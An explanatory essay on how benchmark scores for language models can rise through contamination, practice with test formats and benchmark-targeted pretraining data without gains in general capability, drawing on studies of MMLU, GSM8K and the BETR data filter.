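# Why training a language model for one benchmark raises its score without making it generally capable

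## What a benchmark score measures and what general capability means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Developers and their customers compare these models mostly by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand school mathematics problems scored by the share a model gets right. People tend to take a high score on a mathematics benchmark to mean that the model is good at mathematics, or even at reasoning, in general. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) criticizes researchers for often reporting benchmark results and general capabilities as if they were synonyms. They differ because a developer can reach the same score either by making a model more capable overall or by fitting it to that kind of test.

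### How developers make a model

The first and most expensive stage is pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model's task is always to predict the next word. After each mistake, the training program slightly adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but is better at continuing a text than at answering a question.

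The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, usually given as pairs of a request and a good response. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) credits this stage with traits such as following instructions. In the stage after that, reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from a simple check of whether the final number matches the known answer or the code passes its tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) writes this score, called the reward, as a function that takes the request and the model's answer and returns a whole number between 0 and some maximum. Such checks don't require a person to read the answers, so a developer can train the model on enormous numbers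 of problems, provided a program can check them.

Benchmarks usually consist of tasks that are easy to collect and fast to verify automatically, as shash42 observes in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, and these tasks often cover only a narrow part of the ability the benchmark is named for. The tasks that are easiest to score are also the easiest to train on. The *International AI Safety Report* describes developers alternating between post-training (everything after pretraining) and testing until the results satisfy them, so tests shape a model long before anyone publishes a score.

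### From answers to a number

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and describes each as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. Its worked example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it agrees with the key. The score is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. About 81% of the benchmarks in the review used exact matching at least in part.

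*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a hypothetical, unlimited pool of similar questions. The aim is to estimate the model's average score over the whole pool. Suppose a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right. If the questions are independent, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, and the pool average plausibly lies between 77.5% and 82.5%. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, notes that sampling error alone could often explain a two-point gap between models on a few thousand questions. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

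*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions for even this modest inference from the questions in a test to others like them: the test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; the questions must be independent draws from a single distribution; and there must be enough of them. Language models may not meet the first condition, since they learn from large parts of the web and most benchmarks are on the web. The second is also doubtful. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a competition paper for students without calculators, which uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it would be a poor guide to how well the model handles large numbers.

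### General capability

General capability is the ability to do well across many kinds of task, including kinds the developer did not train for. This last requirement is the demanding one, and it follows a distinction in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) between handling situations that the system has not met and handling situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. Chollet calls the latter developer-aware generalisation. The definition must account for the developer because a developer who knows what is on the test can supply practice or build in a method, and so do part of the work for the system.

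Chollet uses chess as an example. No one is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and we can reasonably expect that person to learn other things too. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its makers may have built it only to play chess. Chollet points out that with unlimited training data, experimenters can give a system as much skill at a given task as they like. He thinks a benchmark of many tasks has the same defect, because developers know the list in advance and can train a model on each item. That seems right in principle, but the objection weakens as the list grows, because a model prepared separately for several hundred kinds of task is fairly broad, whatever the developer's motive.

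*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) puts the same contrast into symbols. Let f(t) be a model's performance on task t, and let Q be a probability distribution over all the tasks that might come up. The model's generality is the average of f(t) over Q. A benchmark measures f(t) only for a small, fixed set of tasks. No one can write down Q, because that would require knowing every possible task and its probability, so in practice generality is always an estimate.

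Inferring general capability from a benchmark score takes two steps. The first, from 1,000 math word problems to all problems of that sort, is statistical, and the standard error measures its uncertainty. The second, from word problems to tasks such as preparing tax returns or finding a bug in a program, is a different kind of inference, and testing the model on ten thousand more word problems would not make it more reliable.

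Psychologists have long faced this second step with tests of personality and intelligence. It requires what they call construct validity, which means that a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's formulation, measured performance M implies a conclusion I only together with further assumptions A, so anyone drawing that conclusion has to state A and find evidence for it. Bean and colleagues, for instance, judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions and are cautious only when people treat it as a measure of "logical reasoning".

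Some of that evidence can come from other tests. Kearns explains the usual criteria with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, and the two sets of scores should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with scores on a geography quiz. If every benchmark correlates about equally with every other, it is hard to claim that the mathematics tests measure anything specifically mathematical. This can happen when one statistical dimension, called a general factor, accounts for most of the variation in scores.

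### Four parts of a score

A rough decomposition helps to keep the possibilities apart:

score = general capability + skill at this kind of task + familiarity with these items + noise

A benchmark score reflects both general capability, which the model would bring to any task of comparable difficulty, and specific skills that help with one type of question and not much else. For example, a solver who has done many school word problems knows that they seldom contain unnecessary numbers, and knows how to lay out the answer. Layout matters because 21% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review required a structured output format, which can itself cause errors. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates how such specific skills develop. A model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K may still have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 the next one can be closer to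 muscle memory.

Familiarity is even narrower. It means the model was trained on these exact questions, or near copies, and partly recalls the answers. Noise includes chance in which questions the test contains, variation between runs of the model, and mistakes in the answer key.

The sum is a simplification, because the terms interact (a more capable model probably gains more from the same practice) and percentage points are not units of ability. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a forum post, describes the typical benchmark as a mixed collection of tasks that is good for loosely ranking models but unreliable for judging how large an improvement is. Separating the terms is still useful for asking which part of a score would carry over to a different test.

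Two hypothetical models, A and B, both score 80% on a public benchmark of 1,000 arithmetic word problems. A is more capable and has had little practice. B's developer trained it on many similar problems, and some of the benchmark's own questions slipped into its training data. In this example, which ignores noise, the points divide as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 70 | 50 |
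| Skill at arithmetic word problems | 9 | 20 |
| Familiarity with these questions | 1 | 10 |
| **Public benchmark** | **80** | **80** |
| New word problems, never published | 79 | 70 |
| Finding errors in shop invoices, equally hard | 70 | 50 |

The last two rows are held-out tests, whose tasks the developer never had and so could not train on or tune for. The idea is as old as machine learning benchmarks. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* recalls that statisticians prescribed locking test sets in a vault, but practitioners put them on the internet. On the new word problems, B loses the ten points it gained from familiarity, and A loses one. Both keep their skill at word problems, so this test still overstates B's general capability. The full gap of 20 points appears only on the invoices, a kind of task neither developer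 prepared for. A private test with new questions of a familiar type is therefore a good check for memorised answers but a weak one for general capability.

The number of test problems also affects how reliable a gap between scores is. The nine-point gap between A and B is more than four times its standard error with 1,000 new word problems, but only about one and a half times with 100, which is too small to rule out luck.

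### How a score rises without general capability

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, and it raises the familiarity term. Much of it is accidental, because people post, copy and discuss benchmarks on the web, and developers then collect web pages as training data. Even a small amount may be enough to matter. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) estimates that including a single copy of a test set lets a model reach a lower error than any amount of computing could achieve with clean data. Deliberately training on test questions is malpractice, while accidental contamination is better described as negligence, and its seriousness depends on how hard the developer looked for it.

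Checking training data for benchmark questions has become routine. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing all 1,535 of a project's training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items by exact wording, near-duplication and meaning. But *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) points out that it is surprisingly hard to define when a question counts as contaminated, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites work in which detection methods agreed poorly with one another. A search for exact copies still catches the grossest cases, so *Beyond Accuracy* goes too far in concluding that detecting contamination before testing is not a viable option. Still, the disagreement between methods is a good reason to put more trust in held-out tests. Even a perfect search for copies would not address the second term, skill at the kind of task.

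Training on the test task raises that term. The name comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, who use it for any practice that brings knowledge of the test's type of task into training, such as adding question-and-answer material to the pretraining data. They say that it "is not a malpractice". Predicting the next word is very different from answering an exam question, and closing that gap is a large part of a developer's job. *Measuring AI Reasoning* is more critical of a related practice. Many benchmarks come with an official set of practice questions, and if a model has seen those in pretraining, *Measuring AI Reasoning* counts it as "task contamination", because the model no longer faces an unfamiliar task. The two positions are compatible, because a developer can behave properly and still publish a score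 that is weak evidence of general capability.

Benchmark-adjacent data lie between these cases. For example, a developer may have a strong model write thousands of problems that closely resemble a benchmark's items without copying them. Training on such problems mostly improves skill at that kind of task, and most of this training is ordinary engineering. The exception is when the developer uses the test questions as templates, because training on a question with its names and numbers changed makes the test question familiar in nearly the same way as training on the original would. There is no agreed line between a paraphrase and a new problem.

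Specialised post-training is the least questionable way to raise a benchmark score. A developer concentrates fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on mathematics or software repair, and the model gets better at that task. Chollet calls task-specific performance a perfectly appropriate measure when the task is the end goal, as it is for a customer who wants software repaired. The result is misleading when the developer or a journalist presents it as a gain in overall ability.

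The remaining route, reporting only favourable benchmarks, doesn't change the model. A developer may run twenty benchmarks and announce the eight that came out well, or test many versions of a model and publish the best result. The second practice can make noise look like progress. If ten equally good versions would each average 80% over the whole pool of questions, and their luck on a 1,000-question test is independent, the best of them will score about 82% on average. Kearns cites research by Singh and others on how this kind of selective reporting distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Picking flattering benchmarks for an announcement is ordinary salesmanship that readers can allow for, but concealing how many attempts lie behind a published score is malpractice because it leaves readers unable to allow for the selection.

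Goodhart's law describes the incentive behind all of these. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Its popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Microsoft (2026), in an article for software developers, explains that scores drive adoption of AI models, which creates pressure to improve on the benchmarks that count, and model makers tune their training accordingly. This can happen without anyone cheating. Bean and colleagues note that when a whole field works to improve on one benchmark, the techniques that survive are those that suit it, so many honest decisions add up to fitting the benchmark. The law has exceptions, though. Researchers competed fiercely for nearly a decade on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, and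 the Max Planck Institute essay reports that the ranking of models held up well on other collections of images, even though the scores did not. The essay is less confident about language models, because nobody outside a company knows what each model was trained on, and a worse one "may have simply crammed better for the test".

### When practice builds general ability

Practice on one kind of task may improve more than the second term of the decomposition. A model trained on mathematics problems might learn to keep track of intermediate results or check its steps, which would also help it with invoices and computer programs. Pretraining is the best argument for taking this possibility seriously. Next-word prediction is a single task with a single score, yet models trained to do it on enough text could also translate, summarise and answer questions.

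The text was extremely varied, however, and that variety may explain the result. Dhar and colleagues offer some theoretical support for broad training. They find that training on n tasks together, rather than on one, shrinks a mathematical bound on the model's error by a factor of roughly √n. But this applies only to tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. If a developer trains on one benchmark's format, that distribution may be so narrow that it excludes almost every task of interest.

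Researchers have to measure transfer, the improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another, case by case. The cleanest way is to take two copies of a model, train only one of them on a task, and test both on that task and on very different ones. Suppose training raises one copy's score on new word problems from 50% to 70%. If its score on invoices also rises from 50% to 62%, while the untrained copy stays at 50%, more than half the gain has transferred. No change on invoices would indicate narrow fitting, and a drop to 45% would indicate that the training had made the model worse at invoices. The choice of outside tasks matters because almost any training in mathematics will look general if researchers test it only on more mathematics.

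## Models that had practised the test format: MMLU and GSM8K

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who coined the term "training on the test task", studied it using MMLU and GSM8K, which they consider arguably the most influential benchmarks of 2022 to 2024. They wanted to know why base models from late 2023 onward scored so much higher than earlier models trained with the same amount of compute. They attributed the difference mostly to the newer models having had more practice at the kind of question in these benchmarks.

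### The two benchmarks

MMLU is mainly a test of knowledge. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from free sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. The model normally reads the question and the lettered options, and its answer is whichever of A, B, C and D it rates most probable as the next piece of text. To score well, it has to know the fact and match it to the right letter.

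The original MMLU results were an early hint that practising the test format raises scores. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did no better than guessing, and the 175-billion version scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA, which had been fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets but not on MMLU, scored 48.9% with only 11 billion parameters. The two models differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that fine-tuning caused the higher score.

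GSM8K consists of 8,500 school word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) wrote that a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. They also estimated, using an extrapolation they called naive, that a fine-tuned model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80%. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported that fine-tuning a model with 1.3 billion parameters on machine-written problems in GSM8K's style had raised its score from 44.6% to 68.2%. The score was still below 80%, but the model was more than seven million times smaller than the size estimated in 2021.

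### The newer models' lead

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which developers had trained between 2021 and mid-2024 and which ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. A fair comparison has to allow for the computing that went into each one. They estimated it with the usual rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, and C is measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Meta's Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs. Its successor Llama 3 8B is far smaller but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, so the two used similar amounts of training compute.

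The study splits the models at November 2023 because developers' technical reports began to describe relevant changes in pretraining around then. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo mixed instruction data (requests paired with answers) into the pretraining text. For StableLM 2, Stability AI rewrote some of the text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta used a less direct method for Gemma and Llama 3, choosing the mixture of pretraining data partly by how well trial models did on benchmarks.

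The next step was to fit this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, r is the score from guessing, N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise. Under the first term, a model scores at chance until its compute passes a threshold cₑ, after which its accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The quantity of interest is θ, the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute.

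The gap was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, both statistically significant. Moving the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024 still left gaps of at least 5.6 and 14.6 points. Taken at face value, these gaps would mean that developers had found a much better way to turn computing power into knowledge and reasoning.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same extra practice, because they lacked access to most developers' pretraining data and so could not measure and subtract each model's earlier practice. For MMLU, they used the auxiliary training set distributed with the benchmark, which contains about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, they combined two public collections of mathematics problems, totalling about 600,000 examples. They fine-tuned each model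 with three passes through the data, then reran the original tests and refitted the equation.

The gap between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and on MMLU the newer models were now slightly behind. The gap closed because many older models rose from chance to more than ten points above it, while the newer ones gained comparatively little, as one would expect if they had already had similar training.

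The experimenters then tried to produce the gap on purpose, using only older models. They made two copies of each and fine-tuned one on the practice data. The practised copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. Fine-tuning both groups again cut the difference to 0.6 points on each benchmark. This is the most convincing part of the study, because the two groups started out identical and differed only in whether they had practised.

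The correction also changed comparisons between developers. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models beat Llama 2 at equal compute, and the Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, scored near chance on MMLU at every size. After it, all three families scored about the same at equal compute. The correction moved the 56 models' MMLU ranks by 4.8 places on average and by as many as 16.

### Changing the question format

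The newer models' scores could also have come from memorising test questions. To separate the effect of memorisation from that of practice with the format, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the questions and changed how they asked them. They used two more benchmarks, ARC Challenge (grade-school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). The standard scoring for both is a "cloze" method, in which the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as its choice. The model is never shown a list of lettered options.

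With cloze scoring, the newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, with lettered options, the newer models led by more than 11 points on both. Their lead on MMLU itself nearly vanished when it was scored by the cloze method. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Cloze scoring | Lettered options | Lettered options, after equal practice |
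|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions. If they had simply known more, their lead should have held under cloze scoring too, and it didn't. Leaked questions are also a poor explanation, since a model that had memorised ARC's answers would probably have shown some advantage under cloze scoring. In the last column, the ARC and HellaSwag gaps closed after practice on MMLU's auxiliary set, so the practice data had to resemble the task but didn't have to resemble the particular test.

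*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) is consistent with this. It tracks when a single model becomes able to retrieve facts in different formats during pretraining. The model could complete factual sentences at 70,000 training steps and answer ordinary multiple-choice questions at 99,000, but it could not answer a negated version of multiple choice until 868,000.

### Sudden emergence

Researchers had noticed that small models score at chance on some benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, but that scores rise sharply past a certain scale. They call such abilities emergent. The pattern worried people because it suggested that nobody could predict a larger model's abilities from smaller models.

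Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models, which had practised least, at several points during fine-tuning, and the threshold cₑ kept falling. On MMLU it began at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly the compute used to train the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice questions it had fallen to 5.6 × 10²⁰, closer to the compute for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The share of the variation in scores explained by a straight line in the logarithm of compute rose from 63% to 95%. On GSM8K the threshold fell by a factor of about 17 over 320,000 examples, and the share explained rose from 52% to 86%.

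Schaeffer and others had already argued that emergence comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement until a model's answers become fully correct. They suggested the Brier score, which gives credit according to the probability a model puts on the right answer. On MMLU, the sharp rise remained under the Brier score, but cloze scoring produced a smooth curve. So the sharp rise on MMLU seems to come mainly from the multiple-choice format, because small models had some of the knowledge but couldn't yet express it as a letter.

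The case that training taught only the test format is weaker for GSM8K, because a worked solution has no equivalent of cloze scoring, and 600,000 mathematics problems may well teach a small model some arithmetic as well as the layout of an answer. On both benchmarks, the threshold moved to a smaller scale, which makes it easier to predict but does not remove it. Results from two benchmarks also cannot show whether other abilities emerge suddenly.

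### How far the inference goes

The equal scores are good evidence that practice produced most of the earlier gap, but weaker evidence that newer and older models were otherwise equally capable. In a separate causal analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that the part of the newer models' advantage not due to practice was −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2 points. A true advantage of six points on GSM8K, about a third of the original gap, is within two standard errors of that estimate, so the data don't rule it out.

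The correction also assumes that additional practice eventually stops helping. Otherwise, a model that saw millions of test-like questions in pretraining would still be better prepared than one that saw none, even after both had trained on another 100,000. The authors point out that the older models did catch up, which suggests that they had reached the point where more practice stops helping. But the same result could occur if the newer models were still better practised and slightly weaker otherwise. That seems unlikely, though this design can't exclude it.

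More practice can harm models that have already trained heavily on a task. At the standard learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of several newer models, including Qwen 2 and Llama 3 8B, so the experimenters used gentler settings for those. As a check on MMLU, they gave every newer model the best of five learning rates and left the older ones at their original settings. The estimated gap moved from −0.5 to +0.5 points, so the choice of settings doesn't explain the MMLU result. The same recipe may not suit today's models, many of which have been through long reinforcement learning on problems much harder than the practice data.

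The correction eliminated the newer models' lead on two harder benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MuSR (multistep reasoning), but only reduced it on two others. The lead fell from 3.6 points to 2.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in MATH, and both remained statistically significant. Part of the reason is that MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while the practice questions mostly had four. When the experimenters removed six wrong options from each question, the remaining lead was 1.6 points and no longer significant. Nobody ran a similar check on MATH, so the small lead there may reflect better mathematical ability or only unfamiliar notation.

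Practising the test format is still useful to anyone who wants school word problems solved, since the model gets 19 more of them right in every hundred. Newer models could also be much cheaper to run, which a comparison at equal computing leaves out. Llama 3 8B, for example, roughly matched Llama 2 70B with about a ninth of the parameters. But the study does undermine the claim that the developers of late 2023 had become much better at turning computing into general ability.

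Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare models that had practised the test format to runners who had trained at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave them an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The analogy is fair for ranking models, but altitude training makes an athlete better at running in general, whereas learning to pick the letter of a multiple-choice answer may help a model with little else.

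### Preparing every model before ranking

The models in these findings are now old and small, with none later than June 2024, but a follow-up has since used the same method. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, including GSM8K, which meant training 1,464 models. The aim was to test whether different benchmarks would then rank the models similarly.

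They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. Between GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. The share of the variation in scores explained by a general factor also rose, from 70% to 86%.

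Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that fine-tuning does not create this agreement by making all the models alike. They ranked the base models, before any fine-tuning, by how well the models predicted ordinary text written in 2025, after their release. This ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. However, they had dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, and that selection probably makes the method look better than it is.

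They say the method measures a model's "potential", as distinct from its performance as released. The distinction is useful because potential matters to somebody choosing a model to adapt for legal work, while the ordinary score is more relevant if the model will be used unchanged.

Developers may have less reason to train their models for a benchmark if they know that its organisers will supply practice. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses this as a game in which each developer receives a reward for its rank, minus the cost of any benchmark-specific training, and proves that ordinary leaderboards generally have no stable outcome. With two developers, for example, the one with the slightly weaker model pays for enough extra training to overtake the other, which then trains enough to regain the lead. The first developer's extra training no longer improves its rank,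 so it stops. The second can then stop too, which returns both to their starting positions.

Prior fine-tuning breaks the cycle because it uses up the gains that take little training. In a case study of one benchmark, after 3,000 steps of shared practice, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change the ranking. Chen and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the only stable outcome is one in which no developer does extra training and the models rank by underlying quality. But their analysis assumes that a developer's extra training only inflates the score, so it doesn't account for what is lost when that training would have taught something useful.

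The right practice data can be hard to find. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, note that MMLU's auxiliary set is largely reading comprehension, although MMLU tests knowledge. They also fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its score on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16% depending on the source. The choice of practice data could therefore decide how models rank.

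Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and almost no outside data. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, to learn the format. It then trains on the benchmark's questions without the answers, and is rewarded when its answer matches the majority answer from its own attempts. When they trained on half the questions and tested on the other half, the scores were almost the same, so training on the test questions themselves made little difference.

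Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several versions of it that other researchers had tuned for reasoning. The tuned versions' reported scores were 27 points higher on average, but most of the difference disappeared after equal practice. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead. Its makers had trained it on the output of a much stronger model, which suggests that this training added some ability that brief practice could not. This exception also supports the method, because it shows that equal practice doesn't erase every difference between models.

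Giving every model the same practice does not correct for leaked answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tests four recent base models on 20 benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K still among them. The testers let each model keep writing after it had answered a question and checked whether it produced other test questions that it had not been shown. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K's test set, including the reference answers, compared with between 0.8% and 5.1% for the other three. It scored 91.21% on GSM8K, or 17.21% if the reproduced questions earn no credit. The lower figure isn't an estimate of its ability, because the model could presumably solve many of the leaked problems anyway. Fine-tuning the other models on word problems would not make the comparison fair, because practice teaches them to work out answers that ERNIE may simply remember.

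## Pretraining data chosen or written to resemble a benchmark

Developers can fit a model to a benchmark without giving it any practice questions, through their choice of pretraining text. The web holds more text than they can use, and much of it is junk, so they filter it by some standard of quality. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple point out that this standard usually comes from benchmarks. A team trains a model on the text that passes a filter, checks the model's scores and adjusts the filter. DCLM-Baseline, one of the stronger existing filters, favours pages that resemble either a Reddit forum for simple explanations or OpenHermes, a collection of instructions and answers. Its makers chose this pair by testing candidates against benchmarks. The Apple researchers instead built a filter that directly selected text for its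 resemblance to the benchmarks, to see what kind of model it would produce.

### How BETR ranks documents

Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking or BETR, uses an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers embedded 10 million web documents and more than 14,000 questions, mostly from the benchmarks' official practice sets. For each question, they ranked all the documents by similarity to it. A document's score is its best rank for any question, so a page about kidneys can score highly by being close to one medical question, however little it resembles the rest. Scoring documents by their average closeness to all the questions produced a model that averaged 58.2% on the benchmarks, compared with 62.2% when using the best rank.

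The 10 million documents were less than 0.1% of the pool, and comparing the rest in the same way would have taken too much computation. The researchers instead trained a small, fast classifier to recognise documents in the top 10%, which had to be among roughly the 200 closest to some question. They then ran the classifier over the whole pool and kept the tenth of the text that it rated highest.

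The selected text was still ordinary web writing. Even the top-ranked documents had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the nearest question, on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. The researchers removed passages that overlapped with test questions from their main pool, but leaving them in changed the average score by only 0.2 points. Filtering with the test questions instead of the practice questions changed it by 0.1 points. Leaked questions therefore contributed almost nothing to the gains, and a developer could have achieved them without using the test set.

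### One benchmark at a time

The researchers call their set of ten standard benchmarks Core. It includes MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC from the previous section, along with TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) and WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous word refers to). They built one dataset for each benchmark and another for all ten together. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens from each dataset. The table gives some of the results, as percentages.

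| Benchmark the data targeted | MMLU | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | **53.0** | 25.3 | 50.8 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | **48.8** | 50.4 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| HellaSwag | 28.7 | 15.6 | **61.5** | 69.0 | 54.1 |
| WinoGrande | 27.7 | 21.7 | 59.8 | **72.2** | 54.6 |
| All ten | 48.9 | 40.4 | 59.9 | 71.0 | 62.3 |

On nine of the ten benchmarks, the data aimed at that benchmark scored highest. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, the data aimed at WinoGrande scored 75.7% and the data aimed at Lambada scored 75.5%, effectively a tie.

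Scores on other benchmarks could fall severely. The model trained on WinoGrande-like text scored 27.7% on MMLU, barely better than guessing. MMLU's lettered options may explain some of that loss, but the same model scored 21.7% on TriviaQA, which has no such options. That was less than half the score of the model trained on TriviaQA-like text. The WinoGrande model had evidently learned fewer facts, since a tenth of the web chosen for its resemblance to sentences about ambiguous words probably contains less history and chemistry.

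Still, training on data aimed at a single benchmark sometimes produced a better model overall. A model trained on unfiltered text averaged 56.0% on Core, and five of the ten single-benchmark datasets led to a higher average. Data aimed at one benchmark also raised scores on others with similar content, which is a limited form of transfer. For example, data aimed at SciQ, a set of science questions, brought the score on ARC's harder questions to 51.2%, almost the same as the 51.4% from data aimed at those questions.

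Aiming at all ten benchmarks avoided most of the trade-offs. The researchers trained more than 500 models of different sizes to compare compute requirements, and found that BETR reached a given Core average with 35% to 55% of the compute that the best existing filters needed. On one data pool, BETR reduced the compute needed relative to unfiltered text by factors ranging from 1.8 on WinoGrande to 10.4 on ARC's easier science questions. Their explanation is that selection helps most when the relevant information is in particular documents, as facts are, and less when a model has to learn a skill from text in general.

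From the Core scores alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that Apple had found a way to get twice as much out of its computers, but checking this requires the results on other tests.

### Many benchmarks at once

The researchers assembled 39 other benchmarks that did not overlap with Core, and used them both as an alternative target and as a held-out test. They also trained models for longer, on 1.4 trillion tokens. These are the average scores, in percent, for models trained on their main data pool.

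| Filter | Ten Core benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at the other 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Compared with DCLM-Baseline, targeting Core raised the score on Core by 1.7 points and lowered it on the other benchmarks by 2.1. The researchers cite Goodhart's law, and the result is a good example of it because Core looks broad. It covers world knowledge, common sense and language understanding, and many teams judge their data on fewer benchmarks.

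A model trained on data fitted to the 39 benchmarks scored 65.0% on Core, which was not a target, compared with 63.3% for a model trained on unfiltered text. This is evidence that fitting data to benchmarks can build broader ability, provided there are enough benchmarks and they differ enough. Core scores stayed flat between one and five target benchmarks, then rose fairly steadily as the researchers added more.

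Diversity may not be the whole explanation. In the shorter training runs, data aimed at the 39 benchmarks averaged 60.9% on Core, while data aimed at a single collection of mathematics questions, DM Mathematics, averaged 60.4%. Data chosen to resemble GitHub code scored 52.3%, which is worse than using no filter. The mathematics filter may have done nearly as well as the broader one because it picks up a lot of question-and-answer text, which would help on most benchmarks. If so, some of the apparent breadth comes from the practice with test formats described in the previous section.

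*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* covers only English text and base models. Later training might narrow or widen the gaps between these models, but the researchers didn't test this.

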